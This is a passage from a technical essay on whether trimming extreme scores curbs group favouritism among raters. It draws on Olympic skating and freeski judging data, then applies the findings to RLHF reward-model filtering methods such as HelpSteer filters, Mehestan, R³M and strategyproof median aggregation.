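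The ISU draws its panels at random. Nine judges from a pool of thirteen mark the first segment. The other four mark the second, along with five drawn from the original nine. This allows 90,090 combinations of panels. Liu and Shen rescored the event under each combination, always with a trimmed mean. Judges who had marked a segment kept their scores, with a small adjustment for who else was on the panel. For the others, the simulation took the average mark from judges with no tie to the top three couples and added the biases estimated for their federations.

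The winner changed in 57.2% of the redraws when the simulated judges had no random noise, and in about 45% when they had a realistic amount.

Some of those changes would happen even on fair panels, since honest judges disagree too. In a separate simulation, Liu and Shen treated each couple's real score as its true quality and gave every judge noise but no bias. The title still changed in 32% to 34% of the redraws. This range is comparable with the 45%, but not with the 57.2%, which leaves out noise. Bias therefore seems to add 11 to 14 percentage points.

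Even that difference is rough. The fair-panel simulation uses the official scores as the true scores, including any bias already in them, so the French couple starts out ahead. The other simulation starts from scores adjusted to remove the bias, which put the French couple behind in the rhythm dance. Some of the gap between 33% and 45% probably comes from these different starting scores.

Comparing panels within the second simulation gives a cleaner result. After trimming, and with noise included, the French couple led the rhythm dance on 65% of panels that had the French judge but not the American, 42% of those with both, 24% of those with neither, and 12% of those with the American but not the French. Seating the French judge raised the couple's trimmed margin by about 0.9 points on average, nearly twice the real margin of 0.46.

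Even with the cap, one judge who gave an extremely high mark could still be expected to raise a couple's score by more than the margin of victory. Judges' totals for the same rhythm dance performance had a standard deviation of 3.00 points, so the cap of 0.20σ is about 0.6 points.

In other events the bias made less difference or none. The women's title changed in 20% to 27% of redraws, compared with 14% to 19% from honest disagreement alone. No redraw changed the winner in the men's or pairs events, where the champions led by more than ten points. None of the redraws were scored with the plain mean, so they measure how much the surviving bias matters but not how much worse the results would be without trimming.

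### From skating scores to scores for text

The formulas should carry over to text better than the percentages. Pass-through depends on the premium divided by the noise, and nobody seems to have measured that ratio for people who favour their own group when scoring AI responses. A developer who measured it could roughly estimate pass-through from the tables above.

Trimming may remove even less of a biased rater's influence from text ratings. Skating judges are trained and follow detailed rules. In Liu and Shen's data, judges' totals for the same performance vary by 3.4 points, a tenth of the variation across all performances. The raters in Ali and colleagues' study of chatbot responses agreed only moderately about toxicity, even within their own demographic group. If honest ratings are widely scattered, a partisan rater can add a bigger premium before the rating is extreme enough to be trimmed.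 On the other hand, some raters may be much more partisan than a professional judge whose marks are published under the judge's name, which could make their ratings easier to trim.

Panels for text are also smaller. With five raters instead of nine, the pass-through for the same premiums falls only slightly, from 97% to about 96% and from 87.5% to about 85%. The cap rises from 0.20σ to 0.34σ because each surviving score now counts for a third of the result. The premium also raises the plain mean more, since it is divided by five instead of nine.

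The model's other assumptions are also doubtful. It assumes that judges score independently, but a biased judge may influence the rest of the panel. Zitzewitz reports that in the seasons before 2002, 70% to 75% of the benefit of having a compatriot judge came through higher marks from the other judges, which may have reflected vote trading. Trimming can't remove an increase that all the judges contribute to. In the newer data, Liu and Shen found much weaker evidence that the other judges gave higher marks once they controlled for skaters' ability. Raters who work alone at a screen also have less opportunity to trade votes. The model also assumes that the premium is fixed, although Krumer and colleagues found that ski judges favoured compatriots less after their sport introduced trimming.

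The largest difference between Olympic judging and reward modelling may be how people use the scores. One panel decides an Olympic title, so noise can easily outweigh a small bias. A reward model learns from thousands of panels, so the noise averages out. Suppose every panel of nine includes one partisan with a premium of 0.64σ. After trimming, each in-group response gains about 0.07σ, while noise moves the score of any single response by about 0.34σ in either direction. The bias is hard to notice in one response, but averaged over a hundred such responses, the noise falls to 0.034σ and the bias is still 0.07σ.

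## What can be trimmed when the labels are pairwise comparisons?

The skating calculations depend on graded scores, which a partisan can push to an extreme. Most preference data consists of choices between two responses, which can't be made more extreme. A vote for response A looks the same whether the rater chose it for its flattery or its merits. A developer can still trim a panel's votes, but doing so has quite a different effect from trimming its scores.

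### Plain votes

Count each vote for A as 1 and each vote for B as 0, and suppose that k of the n raters choose A. Trimming deletes g votes for A and g votes for B:

trimmed share for A = (k − g) / (n − 2g)

(A response with fewer than g votes loses all of them, and the share is then 0 or 1.) If six of nine raters choose A, the Olympic rule leaves five votes out of seven, and A's share rises from 67% to 71%. Rearranging the formula shows why the share moves away from one half:

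trimmed share − 1/2 = (k/n − 1/2) × n / (n − 2g)

Trimming multiplies the more popular response's lead by 9/7 on a panel of nine and by 5/3 on a panel of five. It never changes the majority, so a developer who records only each panel's majority choice gets the same labels with or without trimming.

Trimming does matter if the developer trains on the shares themselves. The table compares a panel of five in which one rater always backs the in-group response with a panel in which the fifth rater behaves like the other four.

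| | Others evenly split: no partisan | Others evenly split: one partisan | Others back it 10% of the time: no partisan | Others back it 10% of the time: one partisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Trimmed share (g = 1) | 0.50 | 0.646 | 0.030 | 0.133 |
| Majority vote | 0.50 | 0.688 | 0.009 | 0.052 |

In the evenly split case, the number of other raters who back the in-group response is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Adding the partisan's vote and trimming gives shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, which average 0.646. Trimming therefore increases the partisan's effect by nearly half, and a majority vote nearly doubles it.

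Trimming helps in the lopsided case because the partisan usually casts the only vote for the in-group response, and the rule deletes that vote. One partisan raises the share by 0.18 without trimming and by 0.10 with it.

If each of the other four raters backs the in-group response with probability p, the pass-through on a panel of five is:

pass-through = (5/3) × (1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴)

The bracket is the chance that the other four raters disagree. If they all agree, the partisan's vote makes no difference after trimming. Otherwise it counts for a third of the result instead of a fifth. Pass-through falls below 100% only when p is less than about 21% or more than about 79%, so trimming votes reduces the partisan's influence on pairs with an obvious winner but increases it on close ones.

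Real raters are fairly close to this boundary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. If the level of disagreement were the same for every pair, about 83% of raters would back the same summary, and the pass-through would be 87%. But pairs vary in difficulty, and group loyalty is most likely to decide the close ones, where trimming amplifies its effect.

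The damage grows in later training. For the evenly split panel, the reward gap rises from 0.41 without trimming to 0.60 with it, and to 0.79 under a majority vote. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the odds multiplier is 57.7 without trimming, about 407 with it, and about 2,656 under a majority vote. These figures assume that a reward model reproduces the shares in its training data, which may be optimistic. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated the two responses about as decisively on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even after training on every rater's label.

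### Keeping only unanimous pairs

Some developers go further and discard any pair on which the panel disagrees. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, tests this. Three raters judged each pair, and the developers trained reward models on three versions of the data: unanimous pairs only, all the labels, or one randomly chosen label per pair. When the reward models scored responses individually, their accuracy on unanimous test pairs was 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% respectively, compared with 66.8% before training. So the unanimity rule made almost no difference to accuracy, at least for judgements of how engaging a chatbot is.

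Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that selecting comparisons for high agreement could even make a reward model less accurate. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the Reddit summary data. The set with a range of agreement levels gave the most accurate model, ahead of the set with the highest agreement, and the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. Their explanation is that raters agree most when one summary is obviously better, and the model learns little from such comparisons.

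Neither experiment measured favouritism, but keeping only unanimous pairs can skew the labels towards the in-group. If one of three raters always backs the in-group response, the panel can never unanimously reject it, so the in-group response wins every pair that is kept.

Keeping only unanimous pairs also fails to remove a milder bias. If two of three raters each pick the in-group response half the time, and the third has a bias of 1.0 in log-odds, the third picks it 73% of the time. The in-group response then wins 58% of all votes, for a reward gap of 0.31, but 73% of unanimous pairs, for a gap of 1.0. A developer would get the same gap of 1.0 by keeping every label from a pool in which every rater had this bias.

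### Single labels

Many datasets don't have several raters per comparison, so there is no panel to trim. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* usually collected only one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, even though taking the most common answer from three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

Other comparisons for the same prompt might provide some context, but *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) notes that preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. A developer who wants to trim must therefore collect richer ratings or look for outliers across the whole dataset.

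### Preference strengths

A graded preference can be extreme in a way that a vote can't. The makers of HelpSteer2-Preference used this to filter their -3 to +3 ratings. Wang and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Out of the three to five ratings for a pair, keep the three that are closest together.
2. If the highest and lowest of those three are more than 2 apart, discard the pair.
3. Average the three ratings and round to the nearest whole number.
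4. If the result is 0, leave the pair out of training.

For example, ratings of -3, -1, 2 and 3 reduce to -1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is removed. The second step removed 10% of pairs, and 22% had a rounded average of 0. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same filter on a later dataset of 40,476 pairs, rated by more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions.

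Unlike a trimmed mean, this filter can take both of the ratings it discards from the same end. It is therefore much better at removing strong partisans but sometimes worse at handling mild ones. In the panels below, positive ratings favour the in-group response.

| Ratings | Plain mean, rounded | Olympic mean, rounded | Closest three, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong partisans: -2, -2, -2, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | -2 |
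| Close pair, no partisan: -2, -1, -1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Same pair, one mild partisan: -2, -1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the first panel, the filter removes both partisans, but the Olympic mean can remove only one. On the last panel, one rater has moved from "slightly worse" to "slightly better", the smallest change the scale allows. That rating matches two honest ones and completes a cluster of three, so the filter discards the two raters who preferred the other response, and the label flips. Under either average, the pair would have rounded to 0 and dropped out of the training data.

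A rater who mildly favours one group can look like part of a consensus. On a close pair, the raters who look like outliers may be the ones who disagree with that rater.

With panels of three, the first step has no ratings to remove, so the only protection is to discard the whole pair. If two raters give -2 and a partisan gives +1, the ratings are 3 apart and the pair is discarded. If the two give +2 and the partisan gives +3, the pair stays. Like the unanimity rule, this removes pairs that the in-group response lost and keeps pairs that it won. A single rater could veto a pair even more easily in the newer dataset, because its makers removed any pair for which one or more raters had chosen "neither response is valid".

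Wang and colleagues report that their filter improved agreement. They measured it with weighted Cohen's kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.843 after the first two steps, and to 0.878 after they excluded the zeros. The newer dataset reached 0.890.

Some of this improvement is automatic, because keeping the three closest of five ratings and discarding the pairs with the widest spread would each increase agreement even if the raters had answered at random. Removing real mistakes may also have contributed, but kappa can't separate the two effects. Kappa also doesn't measure favouritism, since three raters who favour the same group agree closely.

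Inflated strengths can matter even when they don't change which response wins. One of the training methods that Wang and colleagues tested multiplies a pair's loss by its preference strength, and it scored 92.7 on a standard benchmark, compared with 91.5 for the ordinary method. Ratings of 2, 2 and 3 average 2.33, which rounds to 2. If a partisan changes one of the 2s to a 3, the average rounds to 3, and the pair's loss is weighted 50% more heavily. Khorasani and colleagues use strengths from the same two datasets as the margin by which training should separate the two responses, so a partisan who reports a stronger preference has more influence there too.

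### Whole raters

A developer can also judge raters by their overall record and discard all labels from the worst raters. This works with one label per pair, provided that raters share some comparisons with each other or with a trusted reference. Unlike panel-level trimming, it can reveal a bias too small to notice on one panel, because it uses a rater's whole record. However, developers usually measure overall agreement, which is a poor way to find such a bias.

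For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI hired raters who agreed with the researchers often enough and worked fast enough. It gave each rater some comparisons from a shared pool, about 10% to 20% of that rater's work, and dismissed the lowest performers. Agreement with the researchers was also one of four criteria OpenAI used to select raters in later work, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025).

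Suppose a rater agrees with the researchers on 73% of ordinary comparisons, the average in the summary project. In one comparison out of ten, a response has a tie to the rater's group, and the rater always chooses that response. If it deserves to win half the time, the rater agrees with the researchers on 50% of those comparisons. Overall agreement is:

0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50% = 70.7%

Even this completely partisan rater's agreement rate falls by only 2.3 percentage points. With 300 shared comparisons, the sampling error in that rate is about 2.6 points, so the drop would be hard to notice. Agreement in that project ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best raters on the easiest. A cut-off at 68% would keep the partisan rater and remove an impartial one who was careless or had unusual tastes.

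In the summary project, leaving out raters with low agreement did not help the reward model, and neither did leaving out labels that raters were less confident about. Those labels were less useful than the others, but the reward model was more accurate with them than without them. The developers concluded that filtering the data had generally reduced accuracy. This is the closest thing to a test of rater exclusion, although it measured how well the reward model predicted preferences, not whether it favoured any group.

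Other screening rules are meant to catch careless raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, discarded 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. A rater who paid attention but favoured one group would pass all of these checks.

A rule based on self-consistency could reward consistent favouritism. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to raters whose answers change when a question is repeated later, reworded or presented in a different order. But honest raters often change their answers. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons after three days, they chose the same side 68% of the time, and only 59% when their original preference had been slight.

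Loyalty makes answers more stable. If a rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model independently each time, the rater repeats a choice between two equally good responses 50% of the time. A bias of 1.0 in log-odds raises this to 61%, and a rater who always backs the in-group response repeats it every time. On close pairs, the proposed weights would therefore tend to favour the partisan. (The proposal is about whether raters have real preferences at all, and a partisan's preference may be perfectly real.)

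### A separate set of scores for each rater

Votes can't be extreme, but scores derived from many votes can. If a rater has made enough comparisons, a developer can fit a separate set of Bradley–Terry scores to that rater's choices, then combine the raters' scores with a method that limits outliers. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, designed an algorithm for the second half of this process. They call it Mehestan, and it takes each rater's scores as given, however sparse they are:

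1. It rescales every rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. It compares raters who have scored some of the same responses, and stretches or shrinks each rater's scale to match the others'.
3. It shifts each rater's scores up or down to remove general leniency or strictness.
4. It combines the adjusted scores for each response with a modified median.

In steps 2 and 3, the algorithm averages the other raters' suggested adjustments, but first clips any that are too far from the middle. The modified median in step 4 is the value of z that minimises:

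z² / (2L) + the sum of |z − s| over all raters' scores s

Without the first term, this would be an ordinary median. That term pulls the result towards zero, and a larger L weakens the pull. If z doesn't coincide with any rater's score, it equals L times the difference between the number of scores above it and the number below it (above minus below). With L = 0.1, a single rater who gives a response a score of 10 moves the result only to 0.1. If thirty raters all give it a 3, the result reaches 3.

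Allouah and colleagues prove that removing any one rater changes each final score in Mehestan by at most L. The ordinary median has no such guarantee, because a response that only one person has scored gets that person's score.

The algorithm also provably recovers a unanimous ranking if more than (8/L) × r² people score each response, where r is the largest gap between true scores divided by the smallest. For four responses with true scores of -2, -1, 1 and 2, and L = 0.1, that means more than 1,280 raters per response. This condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but it calls for far more than the three to five raters in the HelpSteer datasets.

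Lack of overlap between raters is another obstacle. Mehestan can calibrate two raters' scales against each other only if both have scored at least two of the same responses and each gave those responses different scores. There is no such overlap when every pair contains new responses and has only one label. A developer would then have to fit a separate reward function for each rater, based on features of the text. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this before taking medians to discourage strategic answers.

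Mehestan removes a rater's leniency but not favouritism towards particular responses. Suppose a rater adds one point to in-group responses, which make up half of what the rater scores. Mehestan's third step lowers all of that rater's scores by about half a point. In-group responses are then half a point too high and the rest half a point too low, so the rater still favours in-group responses by one point.

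The median in the last step doesn't do much about a mild bias either. Suppose a fifth of the raters in a very large pool score the in-group response 0.64σ too high, and everyone's noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The mean rises by 0.128σ and the ordinary median by 0.124σ, which is 97% as much. With a bias of 5σ, the mean rises by 1.0σ and the median by 0.32σ. Figure skating showed the same pattern. Mehestan's limit of L per rater adds little, because it applies to each rater separately, so two hundred partisans with L = 0.1 could in principle move a score by 20 points.

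In simulations with 150 raters and 300 items, the algorithm with L = 0.1 did only slightly worse than an unlimited version when everyone was honest, and better when there were attackers. But the attackers all submitted the same random scores and rated every item, while honest raters scored about 8% of items. A partisan who is accurate about everything except one group would be much harder to resist.

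### Outliers in the training loss

The last option is to leave all the labels in and let the reward model decide which ones to discount. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, developed a method of this kind called R³M. It gives each label its own correction term δ, which can explain away a surprising choice:

P(chosen response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ))

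loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred) + λ|δ|

The penalty λ, between 0 and 1, keeps most corrections at zero. During training, the method alternates between updating the reward model and setting each δ to its best value:

δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)), 0)

Under this formula, a label gets a correction only if the reward model gives it a probability below 1 − λ, and the correction raises that probability to exactly 1 − λ. With λ = 0.9, for example, R³M corrects only labels with a probability below 10%. In ordinary training, a label with a very low probability pulls on the scores with a force close to 1, and R³M caps this force at λ. R³M therefore limits an outlier's influence but keeps the label, which makes the method closer to clipping than to trimming.

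When the in-group response is worse by 0.8, impartial raters choose it 31% of the time, and raters with a bias of 1.0 choose it 55% of the time. None of these labels falls below the 10% threshold, so trimming does not remove the bias.

If the in-group response is worse by 2.5, R³M flags votes for it. Impartial raters choose that response 7.6% of the time and partisans 18% of the time, so if a fifth of the pool is partisan, 62% of the flagged votes come from impartial raters. R³M can't separate these votes from the partisan ones because it works one label at a time and doesn't use the rater's identity.

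Partisan labels are harder to catch than random mistakes because they are consistent. Random mistakes don't follow a pattern that a reward model can learn, but labels that all favour praise for one country do. As the model learns to predict these labels, they become less surprising, and honest votes against the responses they favour become more surprising.

The mathematical guarantee for R³M doesn't cover favouritism by a group that supplies a constant share of the labels. Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the learned rewards, and one of its terms is proportional to s/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels and n is the total. The bound therefore approaches zero only if corrupted labels become a vanishing share of the data. A group that supplies 5% of the labels for a small dataset will probably supply about 5% for a large one, so its favouritism won't diminish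 as the dataset grows. If 20% of labels are corrupt, that term alone is at least 51, however large the dataset. An upper bound that high doesn't prove that the method fails, but it is too loose to be useful.

R³M improved results on real preference data. Bukharin and colleagues combined it with direct preference optimisation and used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. On dialogue, R³M won 64.1% of comparisons, against 59.9% for direct preference optimisation alone. On summaries, it won 62.1%, against 57.7%. R³M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, and Claude 3's preferences differed from the flagged labels more often than from the rest.

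A cruder version trains a model once, drops the pairs whose labels fit it badly, and trains again. Deleting pairs this way was riskier than capping. It did slightly better than R³M on summaries, at 62.6%, but fell to 55.1% on dialogue, below the result with no filtering.

In some experiments, the researchers deliberately corrupted the labels. In simulated robot tasks, they made labels noisier for close pairs, judged sequences mostly by their final moments, or reversed the most clear-cut comparisons. R³M beat ordinary training in all but one setting. In the language tasks, they flipped labels at random, and R³M again did better. None of these corruptions resembles the errors of a rater who is reliable on most subjects but favours one group.

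### Testing a trained reward model

We found no experiment that removes the judgements of group-favouring raters, trains a reward model on the rest, and measures how much favouritism the model has learned, though one may exist.

The existing studies of filtering can't fill this gap because they measured accuracy or the quality of the final model's answers, not favouritism. Accuracy can even be misleading if the test labels come from the same pool of raters as the training labels, because a reward model that has learned the raters' favouritism will predict those labels better. A filter that removed favouritism from the training data could then appear to make the reward model worse.

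A modest change to the R³M experiments would allow a direct test. Researchers could give a fifth of the simulated raters a known bias, applied only when one response is connected to their group, instead of flipping labels at random. They could then train a separate reward model after each kind of filtering and measure how much of the bias remains in each model's scores.

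## Do raters judge more fairly when extreme scores are dropped?

The figure skating calculations assumed that each judge's favouritism was fixed and estimated how much of it remains after trimming. But judges know the trimming rule, and knowing it may change how they score. This matters most when the favouritism is small. In freestyle skiing ("freeski") halfpipe, the compatriot premium before trimming was only about a sixth of the ordinary spread between judges' scores for the same run. Dropping the extreme scores removes less than 1% of a bias that small, so trimming could help much there only by changing the scores judges give.

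### Freeski before and after the rule change

Freeski halfpipe judges each give a run a single score of up to 100. Before the 2018/19 season, panels had five judges, all from different countries, and a run's result was the mean of their scores. Since then, panels have usually had six judges, and the highest and lowest scores are dropped. Krumer and colleagues collected 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs from World Cups, World Championships and Olympic Games between 2012 and 2024. They compared each score from a judge of the skier's own nationality with the other scores for the same run, adjusting for how lenient each judge was in each season.

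| | Without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Compatriot premium (points) | 0.365 | 0.125 |
| Men's runs where the compatriot gave the top score | 28.1% | 19.4% |
| Women's runs where the compatriot gave the top score | 27.9% | 21.2% |
| Share expected from unbiased judges | 20% | 16.7% |

The premium fell by two thirds, and the remainder was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.32). Krumer and colleagues conclude that trimming made the judges more sincere.

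However, the fall in the premium is not statistically significant, even though the premium was significant before trimming and insignificant after it. The estimated change is -0.240 points (standard error 0.168), with a 95% confidence interval from about -0.57 to +0.09. The data are therefore compatible with trimming having eliminated the premium and with it having had no effect. The interval for the later premium extends to about 0.37, just far enough to include the earlier value.

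Krumer and colleagues also split the data into ten overlapping subsamples. The change was significant at the 5% level in only one, men's finals, where the premium fell from 0.635 to 0.105. In women's finals, where the stakes were just as high, the premium went from 0.477 to 0.468.

The shares of top scores are somewhat better evidence. Before the change, compatriot judges in men's competitions gave the top score 8.1 percentage points more often than unbiased judges would have. After it, the excess was 2.7 points. That drop is about 2.5 standard errors if every run is treated as an independent observation, but the real uncertainty is larger because the same few dozen judges scored many runs. In women's competitions, the excess fell less, from 7.9 points to 4.5, and was still statistically significant under trimming.

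### Other things that changed

Even if the premium did fall, trimming may not be the reason, because the panels also grew from five judges to six. Krumer and colleagues calculate that if the sixth judge always gave exactly the compatriot's score, the measured premium would shrink by 20%, far less than the 66% they found. An ordinary sixth judge wouldn't change it on average. But this calculation doesn't account for incentives. Each judge has less influence on a larger panel, so a biased judge has less to gain from favouritism whether or not the rule trims any scores.

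One season after trimming began, the head judge also started getting automatic alerts about large gaps between scores. Krumer and colleagues point out that scores for the same run were no less spread out afterwards. This is decent evidence that the alerts didn't push judges towards the middle, but it doesn't show whether they reduced favouritism, because taking a 0.365-point premium away from one judge in five would narrow the spread by only about 0.3%, too little to notice.

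Only 12 of the 55 judges served both before and after the change, with 29 serving before it and 38 after. Adjusting for leniency doesn't solve this problem, because the new judges may also be less partisan. It would be useful to see the result for those 12 judges alone, though they might be too few to give a clear answer.

Finally, favouritism may have been falling even without the new rule. In figure skating, which trimmed its scores throughout, the compatriot premium fell by about 40% between the first two seasons and the last five in Liu and Shen's data. Snowboard halfpipe, which has always used trimming, would be a good comparison. If its compatriot premium also fell after 2018, the new rule would be a much less likely explanation for the freeski result.

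The freeski data make it somewhat more likely that trimming improves judges' behaviour, at least when everyone can see the scores. The estimate of a two-thirds reduction is too uncertain to apply to any other panel.

### Why trimming may not discourage exaggeration

The theory is much less encouraging. Louis and colleagues analyse a game in which each person has an ideal result, reports a number, and wants the trimmed mean of the reports to be as close to that ideal as possible. They prove that with any amount of trimming short of taking the median, everyone except possibly one person ends up reporting the lowest or highest number allowed.

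One of their examples shows why. Five people have ideals of 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the rule is the Olympic mean. Everyone starts by reporting honestly, then one person at a time switches to whichever report suits them best.

| Who changes their report | Reports | Olympic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5, 15, 25, 65, 85 | 35.0 |
| The person who wants 25 reports 0 | 5, 15, 0, 65, 85 | 28.3 |
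| The person who wants 65 reports 100 | 5, 15, 0, 100, 85 | 35.0 |
| The person who wants 15 reports 0 | 5, 0, 0, 100, 85 | 30.0 |
| The person who wants 5 reports 0 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 85 | 28.3 |
| The person who wants 85 reports 100 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 33.3 |

Each change moves the result closer to what the person who made it wants. In the first change, the rule drops the dishonest 0, so the 5 stays in the average and lowers it nearly as much as the 0 would have. By the end, everyone is exaggerating as much as the scale allows, and nobody can gain by giving a less extreme score. Under the plain mean, the same five people would also end up giving scores of 0 and 100, with a result of 40.

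(Louis and colleagues actually use a stricter notion of equilibrium, in which no group of people could change their reports together and all gain. They need it because with trimming, five identical reports are stable whatever the number is. One person who deviates just gets trimmed.)

Under the median, by contrast, honest reports give a result of 25, and the person who wants 65 can't raise it. Reporting 100 leaves the median at 25, and reporting anything below 25 lowers it. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) explain the general result, which Hervé Moulin proved in 1980. If each person likes a result less the further it is from their ideal in either direction, honesty is a weakly dominant strategy under the median, meaning that no other report ever gives that person a better result.

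Moulin's theorem guarantees that people have no reason to misstate the result they want, but the result they want may still be unfair. Suppose a rater sincerely believes that a response praising their country deserves an 8, while everyone else thinks it deserves a 6. Under the median, this rater has no reason to write 10 instead of 8, but their sincere score still includes two points of favouritism.

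### In the laboratory

Louis and colleagues tested their predictions on 135 students in Cyprus. In each round, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100, and each student earned more the closer that number was to their assigned target. Everyone could see all five targets and watch the votes change before time ran out. A third of the students used the plain mean, a third the Olympic mean and a third the median.

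On average, students voted 20.3 points away from their own targets under the plain mean, 19.5 under the Olympic mean and 12.5 under the median. The difference between the two means was not significant. The two students in each group with the most extreme targets did exaggerate significantly less under the Olympic mean than under the plain mean, by 16.8 points instead of 18.7, which is one sign of the effect that supporters of trimming hope for. But the group's results still followed the theory much more closely than they followed honest voting.

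The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that trimming raises the average payoff but lowers the payoff of whoever does worst. This makes sense if trimming moves the result towards the middle voter and away from people at the edges.

Even the median didn't make people honest very often. Puppe and Rollmann had 120 participants in Karlsruhe divide a budget between three projects, again in groups of five. Only 19% of votes were honest under a version of the median, compared with 6% under the mean. (With three projects, the medians may not add up to the budget, so the researchers rescaled them. This makes lying profitable in a few cases, though no participant managed to exploit it.)

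The reason seems to be that most people's votes made no difference. About 60% of votes under the median were best responses to honest voting by everyone else, but almost any vote is a best response if it can't change the result. Participants whose votes decided the result were honest 30% of the time, compared with 16% for the others. When participants didn't know each other's preferences, some said they had "tried to irritate the others". So using the median removes a reason to lie but doesn't give people a reason to be honest. That may be harmless if a developer uses only the median score, but it would be a problem for anyone who also wants to learn about individual raters from their scores.

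### Judges who want to look fair

The students in these experiments were anonymous, and their pay depended only on the result. Ski judges score under their own names, and the published results show the trimmed scores crossed out. Krumer and colleagues suggest that a judge may have to choose between helping a compatriot and appearing unbiased, which could reconcile the theory with the field data.

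On the earlier panel of five, where the other raters gave 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.5, a partisan's 10 raised the Olympic mean no more than a 7.5 would have. Exaggeration survives in theory because trimming doesn't penalise the 10, but the last 2.5 points have no effect on the mean. A partisan with even a slight dislike of looking biased would therefore stop at 7.5.

This is a better explanation for judges avoiding large exaggerations than small ones, because small ones keep nearly all their effect under trimming. Unless the average freeski premium came from a few judges who exaggerated a lot, trimming hardly changed what a partisan judge could gain by exaggerating.

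A general dislike of having their scores dropped would not be enough to stop judges favouring compatriots. Adding a few points to a compatriot's score makes it more likely to be the highest but less likely to be the lowest, so the chance of it being dropped hardly changes. Judges would have to worry specifically about a compatriot's score being dropped for being the highest. That worry would be reasonable, because a suspicious journalist would look for exactly that. But figure skating judges, whose marks are also public, still favour compatriots.

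A wish to look fair could also do harm if it makes judges guess what their colleagues will say instead of reporting what they saw. There is no sign of this in freeski, where the typical spread of scores for a run was about the same after the change, and slightly wider in men's competitions.

### Strategic raters and reward models

Raters can't exaggerate a pairwise vote, but they can still cheat because a reward model combines votes from many comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the standard method works like a Borda count, a voting system that adds up how often each option beats the others, and that this can reward misreporting.

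Suppose five raters each compare every pair of three responses, A, B and C. Three raters rank them B, A, C and the other two rank them A, B, C. If everyone is honest, B wins 8 comparisons, A wins 7 and C wins none, so a Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score. Now suppose the two raters who prefer A pretend to prefer C to B, but still judge A honestly. B then wins only 6 comparisons, so A gets the highest score.

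Trimming one vote from each side of every pair would leave A and B tied, while majority labels would keep B ahead. The raters need to guess A's main rival, which is harder in a real dataset with thousands of prompts. But a rater who wants to promote a whole category, such as responses that praise a country, only needs to mark down its usual competitors.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* develops a defence based on the median. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever get an outcome they prefer by misreporting. The researchers assume that each rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features, so that a rater's preferences amount to a list of weights. Their algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

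1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a margin of error around each rater's estimates.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, allowing the estimates to vary within their margins.
4. Choose the model behaviour that scores best under the least favourable set of medians.

The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With high probability, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is proportional to:

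κ × √(d / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the behaviours the model could adopt. The formula leaves out a logarithmic term. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons from every rater. With thousands of features and a few hundred comparisons per rater, √(d/n) is greater than 1, and the guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

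The gap between the result and the best possible one for the raters as a whole is also bounded. The bound has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k × √(d/n), where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. Adding raters shrinks the first part but increases the second, so a developer who doubles the number of raters needs about four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part the same.

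All of this assumes that the model can vary its average on each feature independently of the others. This seems doubtful for text, because a chatbot can't easily make its answers much more detailed without also making them longer.

The researchers prove that without such an assumption, any fully strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses a classic theorem of voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. For example, suppose a method always follows the first of five raters, who values behaviour A at 1 and behaviour B at 0.99, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 1. The method chooses A, for an average reward of 0.2, when B would have given 0.998.

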